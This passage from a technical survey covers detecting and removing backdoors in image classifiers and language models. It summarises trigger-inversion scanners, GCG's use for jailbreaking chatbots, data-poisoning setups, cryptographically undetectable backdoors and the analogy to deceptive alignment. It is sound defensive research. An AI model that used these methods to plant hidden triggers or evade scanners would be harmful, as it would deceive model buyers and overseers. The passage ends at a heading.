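With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE detected all 20 CIFAR-10 networks with patch triggers, 18 of 20 with filters, 18 of 20 with warps and 19 of 20 with input-dependent triggers, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. When an attacker who knew the method trained the network to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones, detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. This training also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by seven points, which a buyer might notice in ordinary testing.

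UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern but applies them in a different representation of the image. A faint ripple across a photograph changes every pixel, for example, but if you describe the photograph as a sum of waves, it changes only one or two entries. UNICORN writes the triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·d),

where φ converts the image into the new representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is Neural Cleanse. The searcher doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so UNICORN trains two networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while it optimises m and d. The mask may cover at most about 10% of the new representation, and the altered image has to look similar to the original.

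These limits still allow transformations that have nothing to do with the backdoor. UNICORN therefore adds a test like FeatureRE's, in which the neurons that respond to the trigger must produce the target class even when the other activations come from a different image. Without this test, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers fell from 94% to 65%. In the 2023 experiment on CIFAR-10, UNICORN detected 19 of 20 patches, all 20 filters and 18 of 20 warps, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

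### Adding noise to the neurons

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) alters the network instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. These errors are spread over the classes in a clean network, but in a backdoored network many of the misclassified images are assigned to the target class, because the changes activate the neurons that connect the trigger to that class.

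The effect varied from one run to the next, so BAN adds a second step. It finds a mask over the features just before the final layer, separating those needed for correct predictions from the rest. It then removes the needed features, adds the noise and checks the predictions again. A backdoored network assigns far more images to the target class, while a clean network's predictions change little.

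BAN is fast because it doesn't try each class in turn. On an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network it took 56 seconds, compared with 298 for FeatureRE, and on a 121-layer network it took 134 seconds, compared with 6,054. BAN detects the backdoor and can identify a single target, but it doesn't produce a picture of the trigger, so an operator who wants to filter incoming images still needs another method.

### The methods on the same networks

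*BAN* also compares six detectors on 360 CIFAR-10 networks of three designs. One detector, BTI-DBF, separates ordinary features from backdoor features and trains a trigger generator on the difference. Xu and colleagues used their own corrected version of it because the original detected only 5 of 20 patches in one design. Each figure in the table is a total across the three designs, out of 60 networks. A "blend" trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image, and a "reduced colours" trigger lowers the number of colour levels in the image.

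| Method | Patch | Blend | Warp | Input-dependent | Reduced colours | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| TABOR | 56 | 59 | 27 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF, corrected | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 | 9 |
| BAN | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 | 0 |

The paper's main results are average accuracies, which range from 59% for TABOR to 97% for BAN. These averages can mislead because only one network in six was clean. A detector that flagged every network would score 83%, more than UNICORN's 79%.

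UNICORN flagged a third of the clean networks here, although its own paper reported one in 20 on the same dataset. FeatureRE also did worse than in its own paper, on patches as well as on newer triggers. Different settings may explain part of the gap. But both methods report a backdoor when they find a transformation that works often enough, and the more transformations a search allows, the more likely it is to find one that nobody planted. Neural Cleanse, which searches a much narrower space, flagged no clean networks and did better than the other two on patches and blends, but it missed every input-dependent trigger.

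Xu and colleagues suggest that another reason the feature-based methods did worse on patches is that a simple patch leaves a weaker trace in the network's features than a warp does, so methods tuned to strong traces miss it. TABOR's penalties made almost no difference on this benchmark because Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms for them to prevent.

BAN's result calls for some caution because its developers ran the comparison, and FeatureRE and UNICORN had also performed best in the papers that introduced them. Finding no false alarms in 60 networks is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 5%. *BAN* reports that the method also withstood two attacks that hide the difference between triggered and ordinary features, but neither attack was designed to counter neuron noise.

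More recent work has moved to models such as CLIP, which accepts arbitrary text and so has no fixed list of classes to search. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that inversion methods for classifiers can't be applied directly to CLIP. Its method first identifies the target label, using the same tendency as BAN. It computes a perturbation that causes errors on all images and picks the label whose share of the predictions rises most. It then optimises a mask and pattern for that label. Using this reconstruction to remove the backdoor cut the success rate of one strong attack from 98.4% to 0.5%.

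## Searching for triggers made of words, 2019 to 2026

The image searches depend on changing pixels gradually, which text doesn't allow. Researchers have tried two ways around this. One mixes words in adjustable proportions until a single word dominates. The other swaps whole words and uses the gradient only to find promising swaps.

### Tokens and embeddings

BERT, a language model on which many text classifiers are built, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and splits rarer words into several tokens. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which presents a scanner for text classifiers, gives the example of "judgements", which becomes "judgement" and "s". BERT then looks up each token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, in a table. Tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

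Every step after the lookup is smooth, so a searcher can add an unknown embedding to some sentences and adjust its 768 numbers as if they were pixels. However, only 30,522 points in this space correspond to tokens, and the search nearly always ends between them. Liu and colleagues tried this search on a backdoored classifier from TrojAI whose planted trigger was the word "immensity". They found an embedding that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", worked on only a quarter of them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* that training uses only the embeddings of real tokens, so the model's behaviour everywhere else is largely undefined, and many meaningless points happen to produce the target answer.

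Rounding to the nearest token only at the end is therefore unreliable. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes PEZ, a method that rounds at every step instead. PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest real token, so the search always measures its progress on real text. It then applies the change to the unrounded embedding, where small changes accumulate until a different token becomes the nearest one.

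### Mixing words by probability

The lookup can also be written as a multiplication. A token becomes a list of 30,522 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in its own position, and multiplying this "one-hot" list by the table gives the token's embedding. If the list has 0.6 for one token and 0.4 for another, the model receives a mixture of the two embeddings. The searcher can shift these proportions gradually, but the result is usable as a trigger only if nearly all the weight ends up on one token.

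GBDA, a 2021 method for creating adversarial examples, uses the Gumbel-softmax to encourage this. For each position in the trigger, it gives token j the weight

pⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T),

where θⱼ is a score that the search adjusts, gⱼ is random noise and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature T controls how evenly the weight is spread. At a low temperature, each draw of the noise puts almost all the weight on one token, so the model sees something close to a randomly chosen real token, and the searcher can still compute a gradient for the scores.

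Liu and colleagues adapted GBDA to look for triggers, but it failed to recover the planted word "immensity". BERT splits this word into "im", "men" and "sity", and GBDA adjusted the three positions independently. The same tokens, "im", "van" and "duty", ended up ranked highest at all three. No combination of the leading candidates worked on more than 70% of sentences, while the planted word worked on all of them.

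PICCOLO therefore assigns probabilities to whole words. It uses a list of 7,000 common words and a fixed table that converts each one into its tokens, so the weights of "im", "men" and "sity" rise and fall together. In TrojAI's sixth round, where the models classified the sentiment of reviews, 187 backdoored models had a trigger containing a word of several tokens. GBDA missed 70 of these, and PICCOLO caught 59 of the 70.

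PICCOLO's word list is also a weakness. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers that were not on the list, PICCOLO detected 58% of the backdoored models. With a list of 14,000 words that included the triggers, it detected 83%, but their computer's memory could not hold a list of more than 21,000 words.

Long triggers cause a different problem. The search may recover only a few of the words, and those may not set off the backdoor by themselves. One model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it set off the backdoor. The combination "discern belief commentator" did, but "commentator" ranked 330th among PICCOLO's candidates, so testing every combination would have taken far too long.

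PICCOLO can still detect such a model by checking whether it is unusually sensitive to a candidate word. It trains a linear classifier to predict from the model's internal summary of a sentence whether the sentence contains the word. It then compares the classifier's weights with the parts of the summary that most affect the model's answer. For "belief" in this model, the match scored 193, above the threshold of 170, while the most likely word in a clean model scored 119. Without this check, PICCOLO's accuracy on the sixth-round test models fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

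### Lowering the temperature in stages

Shen and colleagues' method, DBS, also mixes all the tokens but changes the temperature during the search. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a softmax without noise gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, it gives the first token a weight of more than 0.99. If the temperature stays high, the search tends to settle on a mixture that isn't a word. Starting at a low temperature tends to leave it stuck on the wrong word, because the loss then rises and falls steeply between tokens.

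DBS starts at a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small, it halves the temperature. If not, it assumes the search is heading towards a wrong solution, so it raises the temperature fivefold (up to a limit of 2) and adds random noise to the scores. This works because the planted trigger has a small loss at every temperature, so a real token with a large loss can't be the trigger. Most optimisation problems offer no such way to tell whether a better solution exists elsewhere.

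### Swapping tokens

The alternative is to keep real tokens throughout. HotFlip, from 2017, uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would change the loss. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ that of its replacement and ∇L the gradient of the loss at e, then

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L.

A single gradient computation therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The universal adversarial triggers method (UAT, 2019) uses these estimates to search for a string that works on many inputs. UAT starts with a filler such as "the the the", averages the gradient over a batch of examples and replaces the tokens one by one, keeping several of the best strings at each step.

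The estimate is accurate for small movements, but swapping a token is a large jump, and the loss can do anything on the way. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG as a way to get chatbots to answer requests that they are trained to refuse. To look for a trigger, the searcher sets the loss to be small when the model gives the target a high probability. GCG then repeats four steps:

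1. It computes the gradient at every position in the string, which gives an estimate for every possible single-token swap.
2. For each position, it shortlists the k tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. It picks a random subset of the shortlisted swaps and runs the model on each one to measure the actual loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest measured loss.

A ten-token string has 300,000 possible single-token swaps if the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. If k is 100, the shortlist has 100 swaps for each of the ten positions, or 1,000 in total, and the searcher might test a few hundred of them.

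As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the current string is "blue river" and its loss is 4.0. Three replacements for "river" are on the shortlist:

| Replacement | Loss estimated from the gradient | Loss measured by running the model |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| stone | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| cloud | 3.6 | 3.4 |

A search that relied only on the estimates would choose "lamp" and make the string worse. GCG chooses "stone", and the next round starts from "blue stone" with a loss of 2.9. An older method, AutoPrompt, also tests its candidates but decides in advance which position to change. GCG compares swaps at all positions, which Maloyan and colleagues say makes it much more effective for the same amount of computation.

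### Generating triggers with another model

T-Miner (2021) trains a second network to find candidate trigger words instead of searching through tokens directly. This network makes small changes to random word sequences so that the suspect classifier gives the wrong answer. T-Miner then collects the words the network inserts most often and tests each one. It needs no clean sentences, which is useful if the seller has kept the data private. Liu and colleagues found that T-Miner classified 88% of its developers' own models correctly, but these were small recurrent networks. Its accuracy on TrojAI's larger models was close to chance.

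*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to generate possible triggers. The model reads training examples from the suspected target class, proposes a pattern, inserts it into other sentences and revises it based on the classifier's output. In one case it picked out "cf" from the examples and confirmed that inserting it changed the classifier's answer. Retraining on the generated examples reduced the average attack success rate from 93% to 14% across four kinds of trigger, including sentences rewritten in the style of the Bible. But the method needs the poisoned training data, so a buyer who has only the model can't use it.

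### Results on text classifiers

Researchers tested these methods on TrojAI's text classifiers. In the sixth round, DBS classified 95.4% of the test models correctly, compared with 85.4% for UAT, and PICCOLO reached 90.7%. GBDA's accuracy was 65% on one type of model and 75% on the other. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the Purdue University team that developed PICCOLO and DBS used trigger inversion to achieve AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 in all five text rounds held between March 2021 and January 2022.

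These classifiers had only a few possible targets to try. The DBS experiments also set the threshold for flagging a model using a quarter of each round's labelled training models, a collection that a buyer with one suspicious model does not have.

Some triggers without fixed words were surprisingly easy to detect. One attack rewrites sentences to begin with a clause such as "when you see", and another replaces words with synonyms. DBS correctly classified 95% and 100% of the models, respectively. Liu and colleagues explain that the rewriting makes certain words much more common in the poisoned examples, so the model learns to respond to those words. A word search can find them, much as a patch search can detect a backdoor whose intended trigger is a warp.

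A third attack was harder to detect because it trains the model to respond only to the full trigger phrase. The attacker does this by adding correctly labelled training examples that contain only parts of the trigger. DBS's accuracy dropped to 87.5%, and it needed a different threshold to reach that. Shen and colleagues also trained models to be less certain of the target when the trigger was present. At the strongest setting, DBS was right only 55% to 65% of the time, but the triggers worked only 43% to 53% of the time.

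### Language models used as classifiers

A large language model can act as a classifier if its instructions limit it to a few one-word answers. The searcher then has a short list of targets again, but many ordinary words make one of those answers more likely. For example, adding "magnificent" to a bad film review makes any model more likely to answer "positive". A search that looks only for influential words will return these ordinary words instead of the trigger.

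Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, penalise such words. They give each candidate string z and target class t the score

L(z) = M(z) + λK(z),

and look for the lowest. M is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of t, averaged over clean examples from the other classes, so it is low when z makes the model confidently wrong. K measures how closely the model's activations for z resemble its activations for genuine examples of class t, so it is high for "magnificent". They also exclude in advance any token that the original model strongly associates with a class.

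The search scores every remaining token by itself and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding each token to each of these, in every order, keeps the best 20 pairs, and repeats the process for strings of three. Li and colleagues tested this on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small Google model, which they trained to judge film reviews. Five had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously". "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. They report three-token results for two models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. They set the maximum length to three, the length of the planted phrase, but a real searcher would not know that length.

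A year later, the same group ran a larger comparison in *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They used two sizes of FLAN-T5 and two of Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight model family, with up to 4 billion parameters. The models either judged film reviews or sorted questions from Yahoo into seven topics. The triggers were "mb" and "Tell me seriously". For "dirty-label" poisoning, the researchers added the trigger to examples from outside the target class and relabelled them as that class, altering 0.5% to 3% of the training examples. For "clean-label" poisoning, they added the trigger only to examples already in the target class, altering 5% to 10% of the training examples.

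The new penalty is high when a candidate trigger moves an example's activations towards the target class in the way that ordinary words do. In one FLAN-T5-small model, "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens without the penalty, behind words such as "Effective" and "adept", and second with it.

The table shows how many planted tokens each method recovered from Qwen3-0.6B at the higher dirty-label rate, which was 3% for the phrase on film reviews and 2% otherwise. There were ten models for each trigger, so the maximum for the three-token phrase is 30.

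| Method | Reviews, "Tell me seriously" | Reviews, "mb" | Topics, "Tell me seriously" | Topics, "mb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 30/30 | 10/10 | 29/30 | 10/10 |
| CSO-LLM without the penalty | 1/30 | 1/10 | 9/30 | 10/10 |
| UAT | 1/30 | 8/10 | 0/30 | 0/10 |
| PICCOLO | 2/30 | not tested | 1/30 | not tested |
| DBS | 0/30 | 0/10 | 3/30 | 0/10 |
| GBDA | 0/30 | 1/10 | 0/30 | 0/10 |

PICCOLO has no score for "mb" because its word list did not include it. It still detected all 10 review models with this trigger, identified the right target, and flagged none of the 10 clean models. It must have done so through other words, so its success at detection is weak evidence that it can recover a trigger. On the seven topics, it detected only 2 of the 10 "mb" models.

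DBS flagged all ten clean review models, although it had reached 95% accuracy in TrojAI. Li and colleagues ran it for more steps than its default but otherwise kept settings chosen for smaller models, which may explain part of the difference. For their own method, they choose settings by planting a known trigger, "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model and checking which settings detect it. This gives a buyer with only one model something to test on, which Neural Cleanse did not do.

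The method took about 23 hours to scan one Qwen3-0.6B review model on a single graphics card, compared with 8 minutes for DBS. By the researchers' formula, growing a string to seven tokens would take about five times as long as growing it to three. A faster version that optimises embeddings directly took 20 minutes and detected almost as many backdoors, but it does not recover the trigger. The search covers only about 58,000 English tokens out of Qwen3's 150,000, because Li and colleagues assume that an attacker would avoid conspicuous foreign text.

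Building a string one token at a time also works only if each part of the trigger has some effect. Liu and colleagues rejected this approach in 2022 because of triggers like the seven-word one. "Discern" was not the most effective word by itself, so the search would have dropped it. Tests on "mb" and a three-token phrase don't show whether the new penalty solves that problem.

An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. When Li and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent" with the target "positive", their method detected none of the ten models. However, other positive words began to set off the backdoor too. The median success rate of 20 such words was 42%, compared with 13% in models with the neutral phrase. An ordinary filter for out-of-place words also removed the trigger from incoming text.

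### When the output is free text

All of these searches need a target for their loss function, but a model that writes freely could have been trained to produce any sentence, including one that nobody would think to try. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) lists the backdoors in some of TrojAI's language models. One of these models responds to "The opposite of special education is general education" with "For the 1936 song see Bojangles of Harlem".

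If the searcher knows the target, GCG can often find a string that produces it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2023 contest that supplied the targets, GCG's best run succeeded almost every time, though its strings rarely matched the planted triggers. Li and colleagues expect that their method could handle a fixed list of longer answers by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each one. They describe unrestricted text as the hardest version of the problem and leave it to future work.

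The Purdue team adapted GCG, GBDA, PEZ, UAT and DBS to search for the trigger and the target together, using 10 tokens for the trigger and 20 for the target. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that allows about 10¹³⁵ combinations. After 1,000 steps, the triggers these methods found almost never made a model produce the matching target exactly, so the team gave credit for partial matches. Even then, the methods' average AUC on 125 models was 0.61, not far above guessing. The team's own scanner, BAIT, which reconstructs the target without searching for the trigger, reached 0.98.

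## Proofs about backdoors that cannot be detected, 2022 to 2026

The searches described so far often fail because the optimiser gets stuck, the word list is too short, or the trigger is of a kind nobody expected. Better methods might fix these practical problems. Since 2022, however, cryptographers have proved that no search could find certain backdoors in a reasonable time. Other proofs show which defences remain possible.

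### Triggers that only a key can produce

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

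The first result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

An attacker can modify any classifier so that it works normally unless its input contains a valid digital signature, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. Finding an input on which the modified and original classifiers differ would require forging a signature, so someone with only black-box access cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. This assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that they do, but nobody has proved it.

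Goldwasser and colleagues show that even someone with a full description of the backdoored classifier, including its weights, cannot efficiently find an input that triggers it. Trigger inversion therefore cannot work here, because a gradient method that found the trigger could also be used to forge signatures.

The backdoor may still be easy to detect. The Next Web (2022) reported that an engineer who looked closely at the model's architecture would notice the signature mechanism, and the paper's design is not meant to hide it. The engineer could then remove the mechanism, or use the public key to recognise triggers in incoming messages, but could not produce a trigger.

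### A backdoor hidden in random weights

The second result concerns someone who has the weights, but it covers only a narrow class of networks with a single hidden layer. The training algorithm draws the weights leading into that layer at random, leaves them fixed, and fits only the output weights. The attacker runs this algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Telling such a network from an honestly trained one would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume these problems are hard, and much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on that assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks of ReLU neurons, a common type, assuming that a certain kind of faint pattern in random data is hard to find.

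This backdoor is also less secure than the signature because the same small change works on every input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can make the same change to any other. The paper left open whether a backdoor in naturally trained networks could both hide in the weights and resist copying.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. A searcher might therefore find an unintended trigger in a network whose planted trigger is undetectable.

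### Whether the proofs apply to real models

Both results assume an attacker who controls training or writes the weights, and neither shows that ordinary training produces such backdoors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box proof needs weights from a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. It adds that the proof came with no test on a real architecture. Developers also normally train every layer after setting the initial weights at random, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not establish whether their white-box backdoor would survive this training.

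Later work extends the white-box guarantee to more general networks, including language models, using obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing its behaviour so that nobody can work out how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this approach is far too inefficient to use, and that even the honest models in these proofs must contain obfuscated programs. They also cite a 2026 result for pre-trained image classifiers, which again assumes that the detector has limited computing power.

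Their own result has no such limit. The weights of backdoored and honest networks have such similar distributions that no test, however long it runs, can tell the networks apart with more than a small advantage over guessing. The networks can be deep, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

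The backdoor also lets the attacker change any input into a distant one that the network treats as almost identical, whereas the backdoors in earlier sections send inputs to a chosen class. Every honestly trained network of this type contains such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker's only advantage is knowing how to produce them, so the weights contain nothing abnormal for a detector to find.

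Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only poison the training data. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and installs it by labelling examples according to the rule. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and obtain a copy of the rule. A cryptographic rule would be too hard to learn from examples, so the attacker couldn't install it by poisoning.

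Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When recovering the key meant solving a hard problem related to lattices, both stayed at chance level.

The proof does not cover an attacker who edits the weights or designs the poisoned inputs around the key. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which someone searching a suspicious model does not have. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide these examples. A five-token string is easy to learn from examples, but that does not help a defender who has never seen it.

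### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. They compare removing one to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 47 + 38, you can pick a random number, say 21, and have the program compute 47 + 21 = 68, 38 − 21 = 17 and then 68 + 17 = 85. If the three calls fail independently, all of them are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if you don't know which sums the program gets wrong.

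The same idea works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the true relationship between inputs and outputs is close to linear. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates. The defender chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most such inputs, so both answers are probably accurate. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the predictions.

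This requires no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables. In the basic version, however, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, so a model with 1,000 inputs has to be very accurate to begin with.

The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defence for cases where the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. The defender adds random noise to the suspicious input many times and averages the model's answers. But an attacker targeting a particular input can also corrupt the answers for all nearby inputs, so the average only combines corrupted answers. The linear method avoids this by querying points that are mostly far from the suspicious input.

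Goldwasser and colleagues also prove results for polynomial relationships and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For some of those functions, the defender can produce an entire clean model more efficiently than by training one from scratch. Every guarantee requires the true relationship to have a known, simple form. Nobody has such a description of which photographs show a stop sign or what a chatbot should answer, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence for real-world models preliminary.

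### Judging one input at a time

A defender can also check each input as it arrives instead of searching the model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some agreed class.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
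3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the function in full and run it on other inputs. The trigger has to be random. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f that already has an exception at the trigger, and create f* by moving the exception elsewhere. The defender would see a function with one exception either way, and couldn't tell whether it was the original.

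Without a limit on computation, the outcome depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that label a number 1 if it is above some cutoff, and 0 otherwise, have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0.

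If the VC dimension is d, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. With d = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, the product is 0.001, so the defender loses about one game in a thousand, give or take that factor. When ε is around one in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing.

A low VC dimension helps the defender because the function's values elsewhere largely determine its value at the suspicious input. The defender runs the function on a small random sample, learns a new function from the answers, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. Most samples miss the few altered inputs, so a majority vote over predictions from many samples usually gives the original answer. If the function's own output differs from the vote, the defender rejects the input. In a class with a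 high VC dimension, the attacker can change one answer without changing the others, so the sample gives the defender no evidence of the change.

Rare triggers are therefore easier to deal with in this game, although ordinary testing is less likely to find them. But neural networks with billions of parameters have a very large VC dimension, so the guarantee applies to them only if the altered inputs are extremely rare.

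The learning step in this proof also takes exponential time. When the defender has to be efficient, Christiano and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the class:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence exists, because the defender can use that algorithm for the vote.
- Defence can be easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many questions the tree asks before answering. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching one that is 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to use such a deep endpoint.
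- For general logical circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation do. Even a defender who holds both the circuit and the trigger cannot tell that anything is wrong.

The check on decision trees resembles the search for neurons that are active only when a trigger is present. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which this approach fails. Two logical formulas differ on a single input, but on random inputs every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so no gate is reserved for the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that responds almost exclusively to the trigger, so a defender might have to simplify a model before inspecting it.

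The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work began, was interested in backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training so that it could misbehave later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that the results apply to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds. A deceptive system would not have to work for a randomly chosen trigger. A defence that relies on learning a new function is also less convincing when a similar learning process may have produced the deception. However, the developer would have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game does not.

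### What makes a backdoor easier to detect

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider detectors that are given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data, but no information about the attacker. They prove that if the number of possible data points is infinite, then for any such detector there is some attack that it can detect no better than by guessing.

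If the number is finite, the training set has to be impossibly large. For black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, the formula from Pichler and colleagues requires more than 10¹¹⁷ training images to keep the error below 5%, even if clean and poisoned data may overlap by only 1%. They stress that detection can still work against particular kinds of attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A model learns a trigger as it learns any other feature of the data, so every defence has to assume something about how triggers differ from ordinary features.

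Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, try to measure that difference. Their team at Indiana University, which took part in TrojAI, compares two distributions of inputs and outputs: the normal task and the task that the attacker wants the model to learn. The distance d between them ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. It depends on four quantities:

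- Pr(B) is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work if someone added it.
- β measures how often triggered inputs occur in the backdoor task, relative to how often the same inputs occur without the trigger in normal data. It rises with the amount of poisoned data.
- κ measures how much rarer triggered inputs are in normal data than the same inputs without the trigger.
- Δ measures how much the outputs for triggered inputs differ between the two tasks.

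If κβ is at least 1, then

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·Pr(B),

where Z is a scaling factor that is close to 1 in the example below.

If a trigger works on one of ten equally common classes, so that Pr(B) is 0.1, and β is also 0.1, the distance is at most 0.01. Someone who saw a single input and output from one of the two tasks, each equally likely, could correctly guess the task at most 50.5% of the time.

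To make the distance much smaller, the attacker has to reduce both κ and Δ. If triggered images are 400 times rarer than normal ones, reducing Δ from 1 to 0.3 hardly changes the lower bound, which stays near 0.0097. If they are only ten times rarer, the same change reduces it to 0.003. Tang and colleagues estimated κ at about 400 for a *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10. That attack had a distance of about 0.0098 and worked on 99.97% of images. Their own attack, designed to keep the distance small, had a distance of about 0.0037 and worked almost as often.

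An attacker can also reduce the distance by poisoning less data, but the backdoor then becomes harder to learn. When the poisoned fraction β fell from 0.1 to 0.005, the success rate of the *BadNets* attack dropped to 39%, while the paper's own attack still worked 79% of the time.

The theorem bounds the distance but does not provide a detector. To connect distance with detection, Tang and colleagues rely on further theoretical results and on tests with six existing detectors, which were worse at detecting backdoors closer to the normal task. A buyer can't calculate the distance for a suspicious model, because estimating κ and Δ requires the trigger.

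The analysis suggests which attacker mistakes help a searcher. Reese and colleagues explain that real backdoors often respond to slightly altered versions of the trigger, which increases Pr(B), and can also change the model's answers on inputs with no trigger, which increases β. Both effects move the backdoor task further from the normal one and give a search more inputs that it could find in place of the planted trigger.

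## Working triggers that are not the planted ones: language-model contests, 2023 to 2026

Someone who finds a working trigger in a suspect language model usually can't tell whether it was planted or unintended. Contests and benchmarks are the best evidence on how often a search finds the planted trigger, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and can check.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

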